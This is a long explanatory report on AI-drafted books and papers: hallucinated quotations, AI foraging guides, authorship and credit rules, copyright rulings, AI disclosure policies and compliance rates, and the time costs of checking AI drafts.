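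This is much weaker evidence than the Rosenbaum case. Only one author reported the false quotations, which were in the advertising and not in the book, and the author named neither the novel nor the publisher. If the account is accurate, though, the publisher could easily have avoided the error, because it had the novel's full text and could have searched it for each quotation in seconds.

Staff at Macmillan also told *Wired* about NOA, a chatbot the company introduced in 2024 and later phased out. The company encouraged employees to use it for emails, market research and brainstorming, but one found it counterproductive. Macmillan is now trying to bring in Google's Gemini. Kelly Collins, a vice president there, said its leaders had issued no directive to use Gemini "for any part of the publishing process", though that does not rule out staff choosing to use it.

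Hachette withdrew a forthcoming horror novel in March 2026 over claims that AI wrote parts of it, and the author blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern University.

### Guides that could injure a reader

A self-published book can go on sale without any of the readers in the table above checking it. This is more dangerous for a guide to wild mushrooms, where an error can kill someone, than for a novel, which at worst wastes a reader's evening.

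The death cap causes most fatal mushroom poisonings and can look like several edible species. One of the best ways to identify it is by the cup-shaped sac at the base of its stem, but the sac is often underground, so a picker who cuts the stem may never see it. Survivors have said the mushroom tasted good, and symptoms usually begin six hours or more after the meal, when the poison is already damaging the liver. A foraging guide that leaves out the sac, or suggests tasting as a test, could therefore be lethal even if everything else in it is correct.

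The New York Mycological Society warned in August 2023 that foraging books written by AI were flooding Amazon and other shops, and that choosing a book by a known author could be a matter of life or death. *The Guardian* then had Originality.ai test samples from four such books, and its detector rated all of them as AI text. Leon Frey, a foraging guide, read the samples and objected that they referred to smell and taste as identifying features, which seemed to encourage tasting. Amazon removed several books. The detector scores are weak evidence by today's standards, but the advice is dangerous whoever wrote it.

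There is much less evidence of actual injury. In August 2024 an anonymous user of a British legal advice forum described a family that went to hospital after relying on a mushroom guide whose text and pictures showed signs of AI. The user did not name the book or the shop, and there seems to be no public confirmation of the poisoning. Doctors may not ask poisoned patients which book they used, so confirmed cases could be rare even if such injuries occur.

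The best-documented case predates language models. In 1988 two people in California became critically ill after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had imported the book from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. A federal appeals court ruled in 1991 that Putnam had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. The ruling helps explain why a US publisher can leave fact-checking to its authors even when errors could be fatal.

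AI mainly increases the number of unchecked guides on sale. Originality.ai reported in 2025 that 82% of 558 new herbal remedy books on Amazon were probably written by AI. The company sells detection software, and its figure counts books with AI text, whether or not their advice is dangerous. Still, someone who produces guides in bulk is unlikely to have tested each one in the woods or the clinic, and a beginner who buys one cannot tell what is missing.

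### Why nobody knows how common these errors are

No audit of books appears to be comparable to those that checked millions of journal papers. The closest large study measured how much of the text in self-published fiction came from AI but did not check for errors.

Books are harder to audit than journal articles. Many journals deposit their reference lists in open databases, but trade publishers rarely do. The full text of books is under copyright, and their notes often mix sources with commentary. A program that looks up titles would not have flagged the Barrett quotations, because the book they cite is real.

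The known cases are also a poor guide to how common these errors are. *The Future of Truth*, *The AI Paradox* and the withdrawn Ars Technica article are all about AI, which attracts readers who can recognize hallucinations and reporters interested in the irony of AI errors in writing about AI. A gardening book with as many invented quotations might never make the news. But a few embarrassing cases can also make a rare problem seem routine.

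Researchers could do a manageable audit by choosing 300 recent nonfiction books at random and looking up 20 quotations in each. If they found no invented quotations, they could be about 95% confident that the same check would find one in fewer than 1% of recent nonfiction books. They would also need a baseline sample from before 2022, because authors like Howell misquote people without AI.

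## Who is the author of a text that AI drafted?

Steven Rosenbaum took full responsibility for the false quotations in *The Future of Truth*, including those that AI had made up. He could do so because a person can be responsible for text they didn't compose. An author usually has this responsibility along with credit for the ideas and wording, and copyright, the legal right to stop others from copying the text. Someone who writes a gardening book alone has all three. If a model drafts the book from a one-line request, the person named on the cover is still responsible for a wrong planting date, but deserves little credit for the prose and, in the United States, probably owns no copyright in it.

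Journals' formal policies require the author to be a person, who is responsible for the text. Who deserves credit is much less settled, especially when the model supplied the ideas as well as the sentences.

### Why journals do not accept AI as an author

A few researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release. One nursing education journal published such a paper and later removed the chatbot's name. In February 2023 COPE stated that AI tools cannot be authors. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* records that the society has adopted this statement.

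COPE reasons that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. If a reader finds an impossible drug dose in a published table, the journal needs someone who can produce the data, explain the number and agree to a correction, and whose employer can investigate if the explanation is poor. A model could generate a plausible reply to the journal's email, but nobody could hold the model to it.

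The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, starts from a definition. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
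- final approval of the version to be published;
- agreement to be accountable for the whole work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy.

A model can draft text and may contribute ideas, but it cannot agree to be accountable for them. In January, ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI, and its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to cite AI as an author.

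Under these criteria, writing the sentences is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorship. A doctor who runs a trial, has a model draft the paper and reviews the draft critically can be a full author, while a person who writes every sentence but does nothing else gets only an acknowledgment. AI drafting therefore fits the medical rules fairly easily, as long as the research is the doctor's own.

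Some AI systems now do the research too. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that these systems do not qualify as authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. The scientists who use them have to supervise them, disclose their contribution and answer questions about the work. Even if the company behind a model can bear responsibility, as a manufacturer does for a faulty instrument, it would be a poor substitute for an author, because it did not choose the study and normally never sees the manuscript.

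### What readers take a byline to mean

When AI is left off the byline, readers may think a person wrote the text. *Authorship Statement for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an editorial for a journal on university teaching, describes manuscripts in which the boundaries between human work, AI editing and AI-generated content are unclear and rarely stated. It calls this a "veracity problem" for readers and reviewers.

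Putting a person's name on AI-drafted text is more misleading for some kinds of text than for others. Readers of a laboratory study with twelve listed authors don't assume that all twelve wrote its sentences, and mostly want to know whom to ask about the results. Readers of a personal essay have more reason to feel deceived, because they take the words to be the writer's own.

Adding a model to the byline would be a poor remedy because it would suggest that the model shares the blame for errors. Readers also couldn't tell from the name "ChatGPT" whether it had corrected commas or written everything. ICMJE instead asks authors to report writing help in the acknowledgments and AI data analysis in the methods section. This gives readers better information if authors comply, and the next section discusses compliance.

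### How AI drafting compares with ghostwriting

People put their names to other people's sentences long before language models existed. J.R. Moehringer wrote the memoir *Open* with the tennis player Andre Agassi but declined to have his own name on the cover. Agassi thanked him in the acknowledgments. Few readers objected, since the book told Agassi's life story, which was what they had bought it for.

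Medical journals treat ghostwriting as a serious abuse. Court documents released in 2009 showed that writers paid by the drug company Wyeth had played a major role in 26 papers supporting hormone therapy, which appeared under academics' names. Readers thought they were getting an independent judgment, but the drug's seller had helped write it.

Anyone who objects to AI drafting only because the named author did not write the words would also have to object to *Open*, Andre Agassi's ghostwritten memoir. But a model differs from a ghostwriter in other ways.

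| | Human ghostwriter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Interviews with the named author, and research | What the user supplies, search results and patterns from training |
| Consent | Agrees to the job and can refuse it | Gives none; writers whose work trained it may not have agreed either |
| Accountability | Has a contract and a reputation | The user bears it alone |
| Copyright | Passes to the named author or publisher by contract | Probably does not exist in the model's wording |
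| Price of a book | Often tens of thousands of dollars | A few dollars or less |

A ghostwriter's most useful contribution is a second person's judgment. A ghostwriter who hears an implausible story can phone a witness, and has a reason to. A model may also question the story, but it may fill a gap with an invented scene. Price also matters, because nobody could have paid a ghostwriter for the 445 books that Bill Johns has put on sale.

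Mathematicians have been making a harsher comparison to buying a paper. In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026) warns that a group could train software to pick out important open questions, run AI problem solvers on all of them and turn the few successes into finished papers. Unlike papers from today's mills, these could contain correct and interesting results. In a comment responding to this, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Giovanni Mongardi argued that someone who buys a finished paper and learns its content would look exactly like someone who gives a known question to a model, understands the answer and writes it down. Since everyone condemns the buyer, he concluded, nobody can claim authorship of a result once AI can prove it.

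Mongardi is right that the two papers might be indistinguishable, so a long publication list is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than it used to be. But the buyer's offence is claiming someone else's discovery, and an author who openly credits the model does not do this.

### The minimum-spanning-tree paper

Three computer scientists did that on November 23, 2026. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) answered a question that had been open for decades in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. If a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. An algorithm finds it in linear time if doubling the number of possible links only doubles the work.

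In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that a linear-time method using random choices already existed. The best method without randomness was slightly slower, by a factor that would stay below five for any real network. The new algorithm removes that factor, so it matters more for theory than for practice. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem for about two years.

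According to Aaronson, the three wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say their own part was to verify the work carefully, then simplify and clarify it. This resembles the case in the first section, where a person writes up a model's ideas, but they don't say in their statement who wrote the sentences.

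The three checked the proof and put their names to it, so responsibility is easy to assign, but credit is harder. ICMJE's authorship criteria do not govern computer science, but they make a good test. The three meet the requirements for critical review, approval and accountability. It is doubtful that they contributed substantially to the conception of the work, since by their own account the model had the main ideas. On a strict reading, the paper has no author, because the humans fail this criterion and the model fails another.

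Somebody has to sign the paper, so a journal with such criteria would need to relax them. It could count verification as a substantial contribution, or it could use the byline to show who vouches for the result and a separate note to explain who or what discovered it. The note is more accurate, and Khanna and colleagues provided roughly that.

Someone who explains an AI-generated proof deserves credit as an expositor, even if the discovery belongs to the model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes how OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once in October 2026, some of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Almost no one had yet understood any of them. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had been trying to prove for as long as Aaronson had known her. She found much of the text unclear and full of unexplained references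 to earlier work. A computer check shows that a theorem is true, but other researchers can build on the proof far more easily once someone has explained it.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. People would get no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if they did it by hand. They might still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or taking responsibility for the result. In the spanning-tree paper, the main ideas would earn no credit, and neither would the simplification if a model could have done it as well. The rule may help a hiring committee decide which skills are still scarce, but it is a misleading record of who did what, because a person's credit for the same work would shrink with each new model.

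A detailed account of who did what avoids much of this difficulty. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, points out that a person may choose the problem, design the prompts, guide the search and select the final argument, while the AI generates the text. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) describes such contributions one at a time. The author had proved a result for complete graphs, in which every pair of points is linked, and GPT-6 Astra extended it to all graphs. Another part began with a conversation between the author and a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, about an algorithm Gawrychowski had developed with two others. The author wondered whether it could be the basis of a new method and asked the model to try. With this account, a reader can credit the author, the model and Gawrychowski separately.

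By contrast, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) acknowledges only that two OpenAI models helped with "some proofs" and with drafting and exposition. The models could have supplied a routine step or the central idea. The same paper cites the new spanning-tree algorithm under the names of Khanna, Putterman and Song, as the usual format requires. The first citations therefore credit only the three humans with ideas that they had openly attributed to a model.

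### Who owns the text

US copyright law protects only the way someone expresses an idea or method, not the idea or method itself, so nobody can own the spanning-tree algorithm through copyright. Copyright in an AI-drafted book depends on whether a human contributed any of the expression.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had applied to register a picture with a machine as its only author. The judges pointed out that the Copyright Act ties the length of protection to the author's lifetime and requires a signature to transfer rights, neither of which makes sense for a machine. COPE makes much the same point about licence agreements. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

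Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so the court did not need to decide how much would be enough for copyright. The US Copyright Office addressed that question in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not make the user an author because they do not give enough control over the wording. People keep the copyright in sentences they wrote themselves, and they can gain it in creative changes to a model's output or a creative arrangement of it.

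Suppose a nutritionist has a model write ten chapters, then adds her own introduction, thoroughly rewrites chapter three and arranges the rest in an original order. She owns the copyright in the introduction, her changes to chapter three and the arrangement. A competitor who copied a page of chapter seven would probably not infringe it. In 2024 the US Copyright Office gave Elisa Shupe this kind of limited protection for *AI Machinations*, a novel written with ChatGPT. It registered her as the author of the selection and arrangement of the AI-generated text, which leaves the individual sentences unprotected.

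When an author sells a book, the publisher pays for the exclusive right to print it. If a model wrote most of the text, that right may not exist. The risk is much lower when a person writes the text and AI edits it, because the person's own expression remains.

### Reusing other people's words and ideas

Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. Copying an idea, or a paragraph from a book published in 1850, can be plagiarism without breaking copyright law. An author who uses a model can plagiarise without knowing it.

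An AI draft can copy wording that the model memorised in training. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. It had memorised far less of most other books they tested, so an author is unlikely to receive a long passage from an obscure novel by accident. For most authors, a greater risk is probably that the model will closely paraphrase a page it has just found by searching.

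In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts describes a software case in which the AI's sources were unusually easy to trace. Marcin Polkowski used AI to build a program for solving optimisation problems and advertised it as "written from scratch". Benjamin Müller, who works on a competing product, pointed out that parts of the code came from two existing programs. Claude had left comments in the code, of a kind rarely found in prose, showing that it had used those programs as a direct reference.

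Ideas are harder to trace than wording. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász observes that people sometimes forget a conversation and later "rediscover" an idea from it. He compares this to a model that has the conversation in its training data. His essay followed complaints about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Critics alleged failures of attribution and confidentiality, and some objected that the company had started work after hearing rumours of progress by the mathematicians Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI denies that the model had learned from their conversations, and Juhász does not claim that it did.

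ICMJE expects authors to be able to assert that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in text that AI produced. Software can help them find copied sentences but is much worse at finding a borrowed argument in new words. Authors can search the literature for the idea, but a specialist will do this far better than a newcomer who relies on the model for the whole subject. Invented references create the reverse problem by crediting people with work they never did.

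### Imitated style and borrowed names

A model can also write a new story in the manner of a living novelist. If it copies no passages, characters or plot, US copyright law gives the novelist little protection, because it does not cover style as such. In the first part of its AI report, published in 2024, the Copyright Office advised against creating a right in artistic style. A good reason for this is that writers learn by imitating one another, and a right to a style would let the first noir novelist sue later ones. The imitated novelist can fairly answer that no human could produce a hundred such books in a month.

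Using the novelist's name is different because it deceives the buyer. In August 2023 Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, found several books on Amazon under her name that she had not written. She believed they were AI-generated. Amazon first asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark, which she had not. It removed the books after her complaint attracted publicity. Copyright did not help her because the text did not come from her books. Trademark law and state laws against the commercial use of a person's name fit such cases better, but a lawsuit can cost far more than a self-published book earns, and a seller using a false name is hard to find.

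### Training on books without permission

Developers have trained models on millions of books, many of them without permission. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled on part of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that three authors had brought against the maker of Claude. He found that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission, because the purpose was to generate new text and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their work. He also found that downloading more than seven million pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use.

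Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, according to the settlement agreement of September 2025. That is roughly $3,100 for each of about 480,000 listed books, before legal fees. Authors often share this money with their publishers. The agreement covers past conduct and does not license future training. Because the payment is for piracy, an author whose book a developer bought, scanned and used for training receives nothing from it.

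In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, criticised Alsup's reasoning. Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books. Alsup had compared this complaint to objecting that teaching children to write could create more competitors. Neither decision binds other courts. If judges follow Chhabria, later cases may depend on whether AI books take sales from human authors.

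## Should authors have to disclose AI use, and do they?

Most journals now require authors to state whether and how they used AI. Few published papers contain such a statement, although the share is rising and is much higher at two AI conferences. Readers of self-published books usually aren't told whether AI was used, because Amazon collects this information but apparently does not show it to buyers.

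### What the rules require

The rules differ in who receives the disclosure and in how much help from a model triggers it.

| Rule | Who learns of the AI use | What triggers the rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE (medical journals) | Editors and readers | Any use in producing the work | Correction, or possibly a misconduct case |
| Elsevier | Readers, in a section before the references | More than basic checks such as grammar and spelling | The journal can reject, correct or retract the paper |
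| Springer Nature | Readers, usually in the methods section | More than copy-editing | The journal can reject, correct or retract the paper |
| Amazon Kindle Direct Publishing | Amazon | A model created the text, even if a person then edited it heavily | Amazon can reject or remove the book |
| Authors Guild label | Nobody; the label tells readers that a person wrote the book | More than a trivial amount of AI text makes a book ineligible | Trademark and contract claims |
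| EU AI Act | Readers, at the start of the text | AI wrote or altered a text on a matter of public interest, and nobody reviewed it and took responsibility | Fines |

Suppose a nurse writes a guide to living with diabetes and has a model rewrite many of the sentences to read better. If the nurse submits it to a medical journal, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* requires the nurse to describe this help in both the cover letter and the article. *JAMA* also requires authors to disclose AI editing. A Springer Nature journal might not, because the publisher exempts copy-editing, according to the software vendor AlfredScholar. If the nurse self-publishes the guide as a book, Amazon's *Content Guidelines* class it as "AI-assisted", which authors don't have to report. But the rewriting would make the book ineligible for the Authors Guild's label.

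If the model wrote the first draft instead, Amazon would require the nurse to report the text as "AI-generated", however much the nurse later revised it. Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform* covered the rule when Amazon introduced it in 2023. Only *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*, from Inkfluence AI, a vendor of AI writing tools, states outright that buyers cannot see the disclosure.

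The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, wants shops to label books that contain significant AI text. Until shops do this, the Guild lets authors label books that don't contain such text. Its *Human Authored FAQ* allows word-level corrections from a spelling or grammar checker but not rewritten sentences. The Guild verifies the author's identity, limits how many new titles an author can register in a year and charges non-members $10 per title. It doesn't vet the books. Instead, authors sign a promise, and the Guild can take action if it discovers that the promise was false. The Guild fairly compares this promise to the warranties authors give their publishers, but neither helps anyone find errors.

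### The EU's label and its exception

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to label published text that AI generated or altered if the text aims to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. According to guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July, this requirement doesn't apply to AI-generated fantasy novels, but it does apply to a self-published AI-generated book on climate change if no competent person has reviewed it.

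The disclosure duty does not apply if the text has been reviewed by a person or was under an editor's control, and a named person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The review has to address substance, and the Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. A spelling check alone or a review by another AI system does not count. A publisher loses the exception if it has AI make substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

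The Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review, so most AI-drafted journal articles will probably need no label. Trade nonfiction is harder to classify. Most book publishers leave fact-checking to the author, and if the author doesn't do it either, the exception should not apply, even if several people have edited the book. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that the guidelines are not binding, although national authorities are meant to follow them when enforcing the law.

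Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. A self-employed author with a turnover of €20,000 would risk at most €600 if the authorities treated the author as a small business. That is a weak deterrent for someone who publishes unchecked guides in bulk, and an authority would first have to show that AI produced the text.

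### How many authors comply

The largest study of compliance is He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025). Of the 5,114 leading journals they examined in January 2025, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI use by authors and most of the rest had no policy. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI writing help.

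The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. He and Bu compared the later figure with their estimate of AI text and calculated that only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it. AI text increased as fast in journals with policies as in those without.

The true gap between AI use and disclosure could be smaller. He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they may have missed declarations in a separate section before the references, where Elsevier asks authors to put them. Their method also cannot distinguish drafting from grammar correction, which many journals don't require authors to disclose. But these problems are unlikely to account for most of a fortyfold gap.

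Sweeney and colleagues found an even wider gap between AI use and disclosure. They detected AI text in 89.8% of 196 articles from ten orthopaedic journals that all required disclosure, but only 1.0% of the articles disclosed AI use. Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026), in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, suspect that unclear rules explain part of this gap. They reviewed the policies of 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals. One had changed publishers but still displayed its former publisher's AI policy.

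More recent figures are higher. *Lexical Diffusion* reports that 28 of 633 articles in one ophthalmology journal disclosed AI writing help between January 2024 and May 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) cites about 6% for the *JAMA* group's journals in late 2025. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found much higher rates at the AI conference ICLR, where authors write their own statement, and at the language technology conference EMNLP, where they answer a checklist.

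| Papers | AI use disclosed | AI text detected |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu's sample, early 2025 | 0.43% | About 17% |
| Ten orthopaedic journals | 1.0% | 89.8% of articles |
| One ophthalmology journal, 2024–26 | 4.4% | – |
| 13 *JAMA* Network journals, late 2025 | About 6% | – |
| EMNLP | 40% | – |
| ICLR submissions | 64% | – |

The conference figures suggest that many authors will disclose AI use under some conditions. One possible reason is that the conferences ask directly, and an author may feel less dishonest skipping an optional sentence in the acknowledgments than giving a false answer to a direct question. AI researchers may also worry less about admitting that they use AI.

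But many of the statements contain little information. At EMNLP, 91% were short. At ICLR, the same comprehensive-looking paragraph appeared in unrelated papers, which suggests that authors copied it instead of describing what they had done.

Authors also admit that they don't always disclose AI use. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a Springer Nature survey in which researchers left about half of their AI use undisclosed. Early-career researchers and doctoral students left more than three-quarters of theirs undisclosed. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* describes a separate *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% said they had not done this but would be willing to.

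None of the 14,419 self-published fiction books in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* told readers whether it contained AI text, although a fifth contained a substantial amount. Their authors may still have followed Amazon's rule by reporting the text to Amazon, but there seems to be no public record of how many did.

### Reasons to require disclosure

Disclosure lets readers decide when to accept AI-written text. Someone who would happily use an AI-drafted phone manual may want a memoir in the writer's own words, but cannot tell from the cover whether AI was used to write it.

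Disclosure can also show editors where errors are likely. If an author says that a model suggested the references, an editor can look those up first. If the model only corrected plurals and articles, the editor can spend that time on something else. Disclosure helps in this way only if someone acts on it. Steven Rosenbaum disclosed in the acknowledgments of *The Future of Truth* that he had used AI for research and writing, and the book still went on sale with false quotations in it.

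A disclosure rule also makes it easier to hold authors to account. An editor who learns that a model secretly drafted a paper may have no grounds for action without such a rule, unless the paper contains an error. The rule makes the concealment itself a breach, and ICMJE warns that journals may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* compares hiding inappropriate AI use to hiding a human ghostwriter. The comparison is convincing when the model supplied arguments or judgments, but not when it only corrected punctuation.

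Finally, honest disclosures help researchers. Saad and Ting relied on them to calibrate their estimate for astronomy. Matsubara, an obstetrician in Japan, thinks such records may be the main value of disclosure.

### Objections to the current rules

Many authors expect disclosing AI use to count against them. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) summarises experiments in which people trusted others less after they disclosed AI use, and discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. It is less clear whether peer reviewers react this way. In one study the paper cites, reviewers' decisions on abstracts did not depend on whether AI had generated the text. In another, weak papers got lower ratings if a detector found AI text in them, but strong papers did not. Neither study shows how reviewers respond when authors themselves disclose AI use.

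Any such penalty would fall mostly on people who write in a second language, because they seem to use AI more, judging by the word counts described earlier. Matsubara adds that these authors may fear criticism for not using AI if their English is awkward. Authors with larger budgets can avoid the problem by paying a human editor.

The thresholds are also hard to apply. *JAMA* requires disclosure if AI helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" the text but not if it only checked grammar and spelling. When Matsubara informally tried prompts for each kind of help, the results were almost the same. Matsubara also argues that after twenty rounds of revision with a model, an author may no longer know which phrases came from it. EASE's *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), written for science editors, warns that they may be unable to distinguish an AI draft edited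 by a person from a human draft edited by AI, which is the distinction Amazon's rule depends on.

A disclosure also doesn't show whether the text is accurate. An author who writes "I used AI for language editing" may have accepted one word or let the model rewrite most of the paper, and in either case may not have checked the result. Of the 29 journals with AI policies in Kelly and colleagues' review, 28 required disclosure, but only 48% of the policies covered verifying AI-generated references. Readers would often learn more if authors stated who checked the references and how.

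### How the rules reward silence

An author deciding whether to disclose has to weigh two risks. The following example uses made-up numbers.

1. Publication is worth 100 points to the author, and the journal accepts half of all similar papers.
2. The author expects that a disclosure would reduce the chance of acceptance from 50% to 45%. It would therefore cost 5 points on average.
3. If the author says nothing, there is a 1% chance that the journal will prove it. The resulting retraction and damage to the author's reputation would cost 200 points, so silence costs 2 points on average.
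4. Silence is cheaper by 3 points.

More generally, silence pays if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught < cost of disclosing.

In this example, the journal could make honesty the better choice by catching more than 2.5% of authors who don't disclose, or by making their punishment more than 2.5 times as harsh. It could also reduce the penalty for disclosing to below 2 points. Authors respond to the penalty they expect, so an imaginary one has the same effect as a real one.

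Catching authors who don't disclose AI use is harder than detecting AI text. Even a correct detector result shows only that a model probably produced some of the wording. If the journal exempts grammar checks from disclosure, the author can reply that they asked only for a grammar check, and Matsubara's comparison suggests that this could be true. An author who wants to deceive can also disguise AI text.

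The authors whose disclosure would be most useful probably have the strongest incentive not to disclose. If readers distrust AI drafting more than AI editing, authors who relied on a model for whole sections have more to lose by saying so. Most disclosures will then describe light use, as the copied paragraphs at ICLR do. If one AI-assisted paper in 40 carries a disclosure, an editor who gives extra checks only to papers with disclosures will miss 97.5% of the AI-assisted ones, probably including most of the riskiest.

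As not disclosing AI use becomes normal, the few authors who do disclose it also stand out more and attract most of the suspicion. Readers can conclude nothing from a missing statement, though they could take it to mean the paper was written without AI if every author who used AI said so.

Booksellers face a similar problem. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* raises the possibility that AI books sell better when their use of AI isn't disclosed, but its data can't be used to test this. Amazon's rule requires disclosure to the company but doesn't show it to buyers, so a truthful answer can't reduce sales and there is little incentive to hide AI use from Amazon. This also means the rule doesn't help buyers who want to know.

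### Ways to make honesty easier

A journal can start by promising not to penalise AI use that follows its rules, as Matsubara recommends. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, say that two medical research journals, the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and *JCI Insight*, want no "penalty" for using AI. Both journals now also require every paper they publish to include an explicit AI statement naming the tools used and the tasks they were used for.

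Editors can keep such a promise but cannot guarantee that reviewers will. A journal could solve this by showing reviewers the statement only after they submit their reports. But reviewers would then not know which parts need extra checking, so the editor would have to arrange those checks separately.

Graded statements would make disclosure more informative. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, proposes matching the detail to the risk. Kelly and colleagues suggest that every author sign an itemised list, with a brief note for grammar help and a fuller account if AI generated references, figures or data analysis. This would help honest authors who don't know what to report and give editors a starting point for checks, though dishonest authors could still understate their AI use.

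Another option is to abolish the exemptions and require authors to disclose all AI use that affects the final text, as *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* recommends. Authors would no longer need to decide where grammar checking ends and editing begins. If nearly everyone disclosed something, the stigma would probably shrink too. But a yes-or-no statement on nearly every paper would be useless for deciding which ones to check. The entries could also become trivial. Jackson and colleagues' own article, for example, discloses that one author used Google searches, which provide AI overviews. Universal disclosure therefore makes most sense when combined with grades.

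Saved drafts and chat transcripts could show whether an author asked a model for corrections or for a whole section, which a detector cannot do. According to AlfredScholar, the medical publisher JMIR asks authors to keep their full prompts and the model's responses, which reviewers can request. Such records would also help an author show that a translation tool corrupted a reference. However, they would be a burden to store and could expose confidential data, and a dishonest author could have a model generate fake drafts. It seems reasonable to ask authors to keep these records but to request them only when a specific problem comes up.

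## Does AI drafting save time at the expense of quality?

AI drafting usually saves the author time, but it can waste time overall because editors, reviewers and readers have to deal with the errors the author leaves in. Much depends on how much effort it takes to tell a good text from a bad one. Computers can now do part of that work in mathematics, but mostly not in history or medicine.

### The trade-off in hours

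If the author would have written the text anyway, the net gain from AI drafting is

drafting time saved − checking time − (number of surviving errors × cost of each).

An error counts against AI drafting only if the author would not have made it without AI. Authors make many errors on their own, such as the inaccurate quotations in medical papers discussed earlier.

Suppose a researcher has a model draft a review article. All the figures in this example are assumptions.

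1. The model saves 30 hours of drafting.
2. The researcher spends 6 hours checking the draft.
3. Three extra errors survive.
4. Each surviving error costs the researcher 1 hour, perhaps to answer a query. It costs other people 10 hours, for example when a reviewer hunts for a missing source or a student builds on a false claim.

The researcher gains 30 − 6 − 3 = 21 hours. Other people lose 30, so the total is a loss of 9 hours.

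If a better model leaves one extra error instead of three, the total changes from a loss to a gain of 13 hours (30 − 6 − 11). The researcher, who chooses the model, would barely notice the improvement because their own gain rises only from 21 hours to 23.

Authors also have too little reason to check. In the original example, suppose ten more hours of checking would catch two of the three errors. That would save other people 20 hours and turn the total into a gain of 3 hours, but it would leave the researcher 8 hours worse off.

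*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time, in which 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. There seems to be no comparable figure for the harm that errors cause readers, which depends heavily on who the readers are. A wrong dose in a treatment guideline can do far more harm than a wrong date in an unread paper.

The formula also leaves out papers written only because drafting became easier. For those, the total has to include all the time editors and reviewers spend on them, as well as any value they have for readers.

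### How much more do AI users write?

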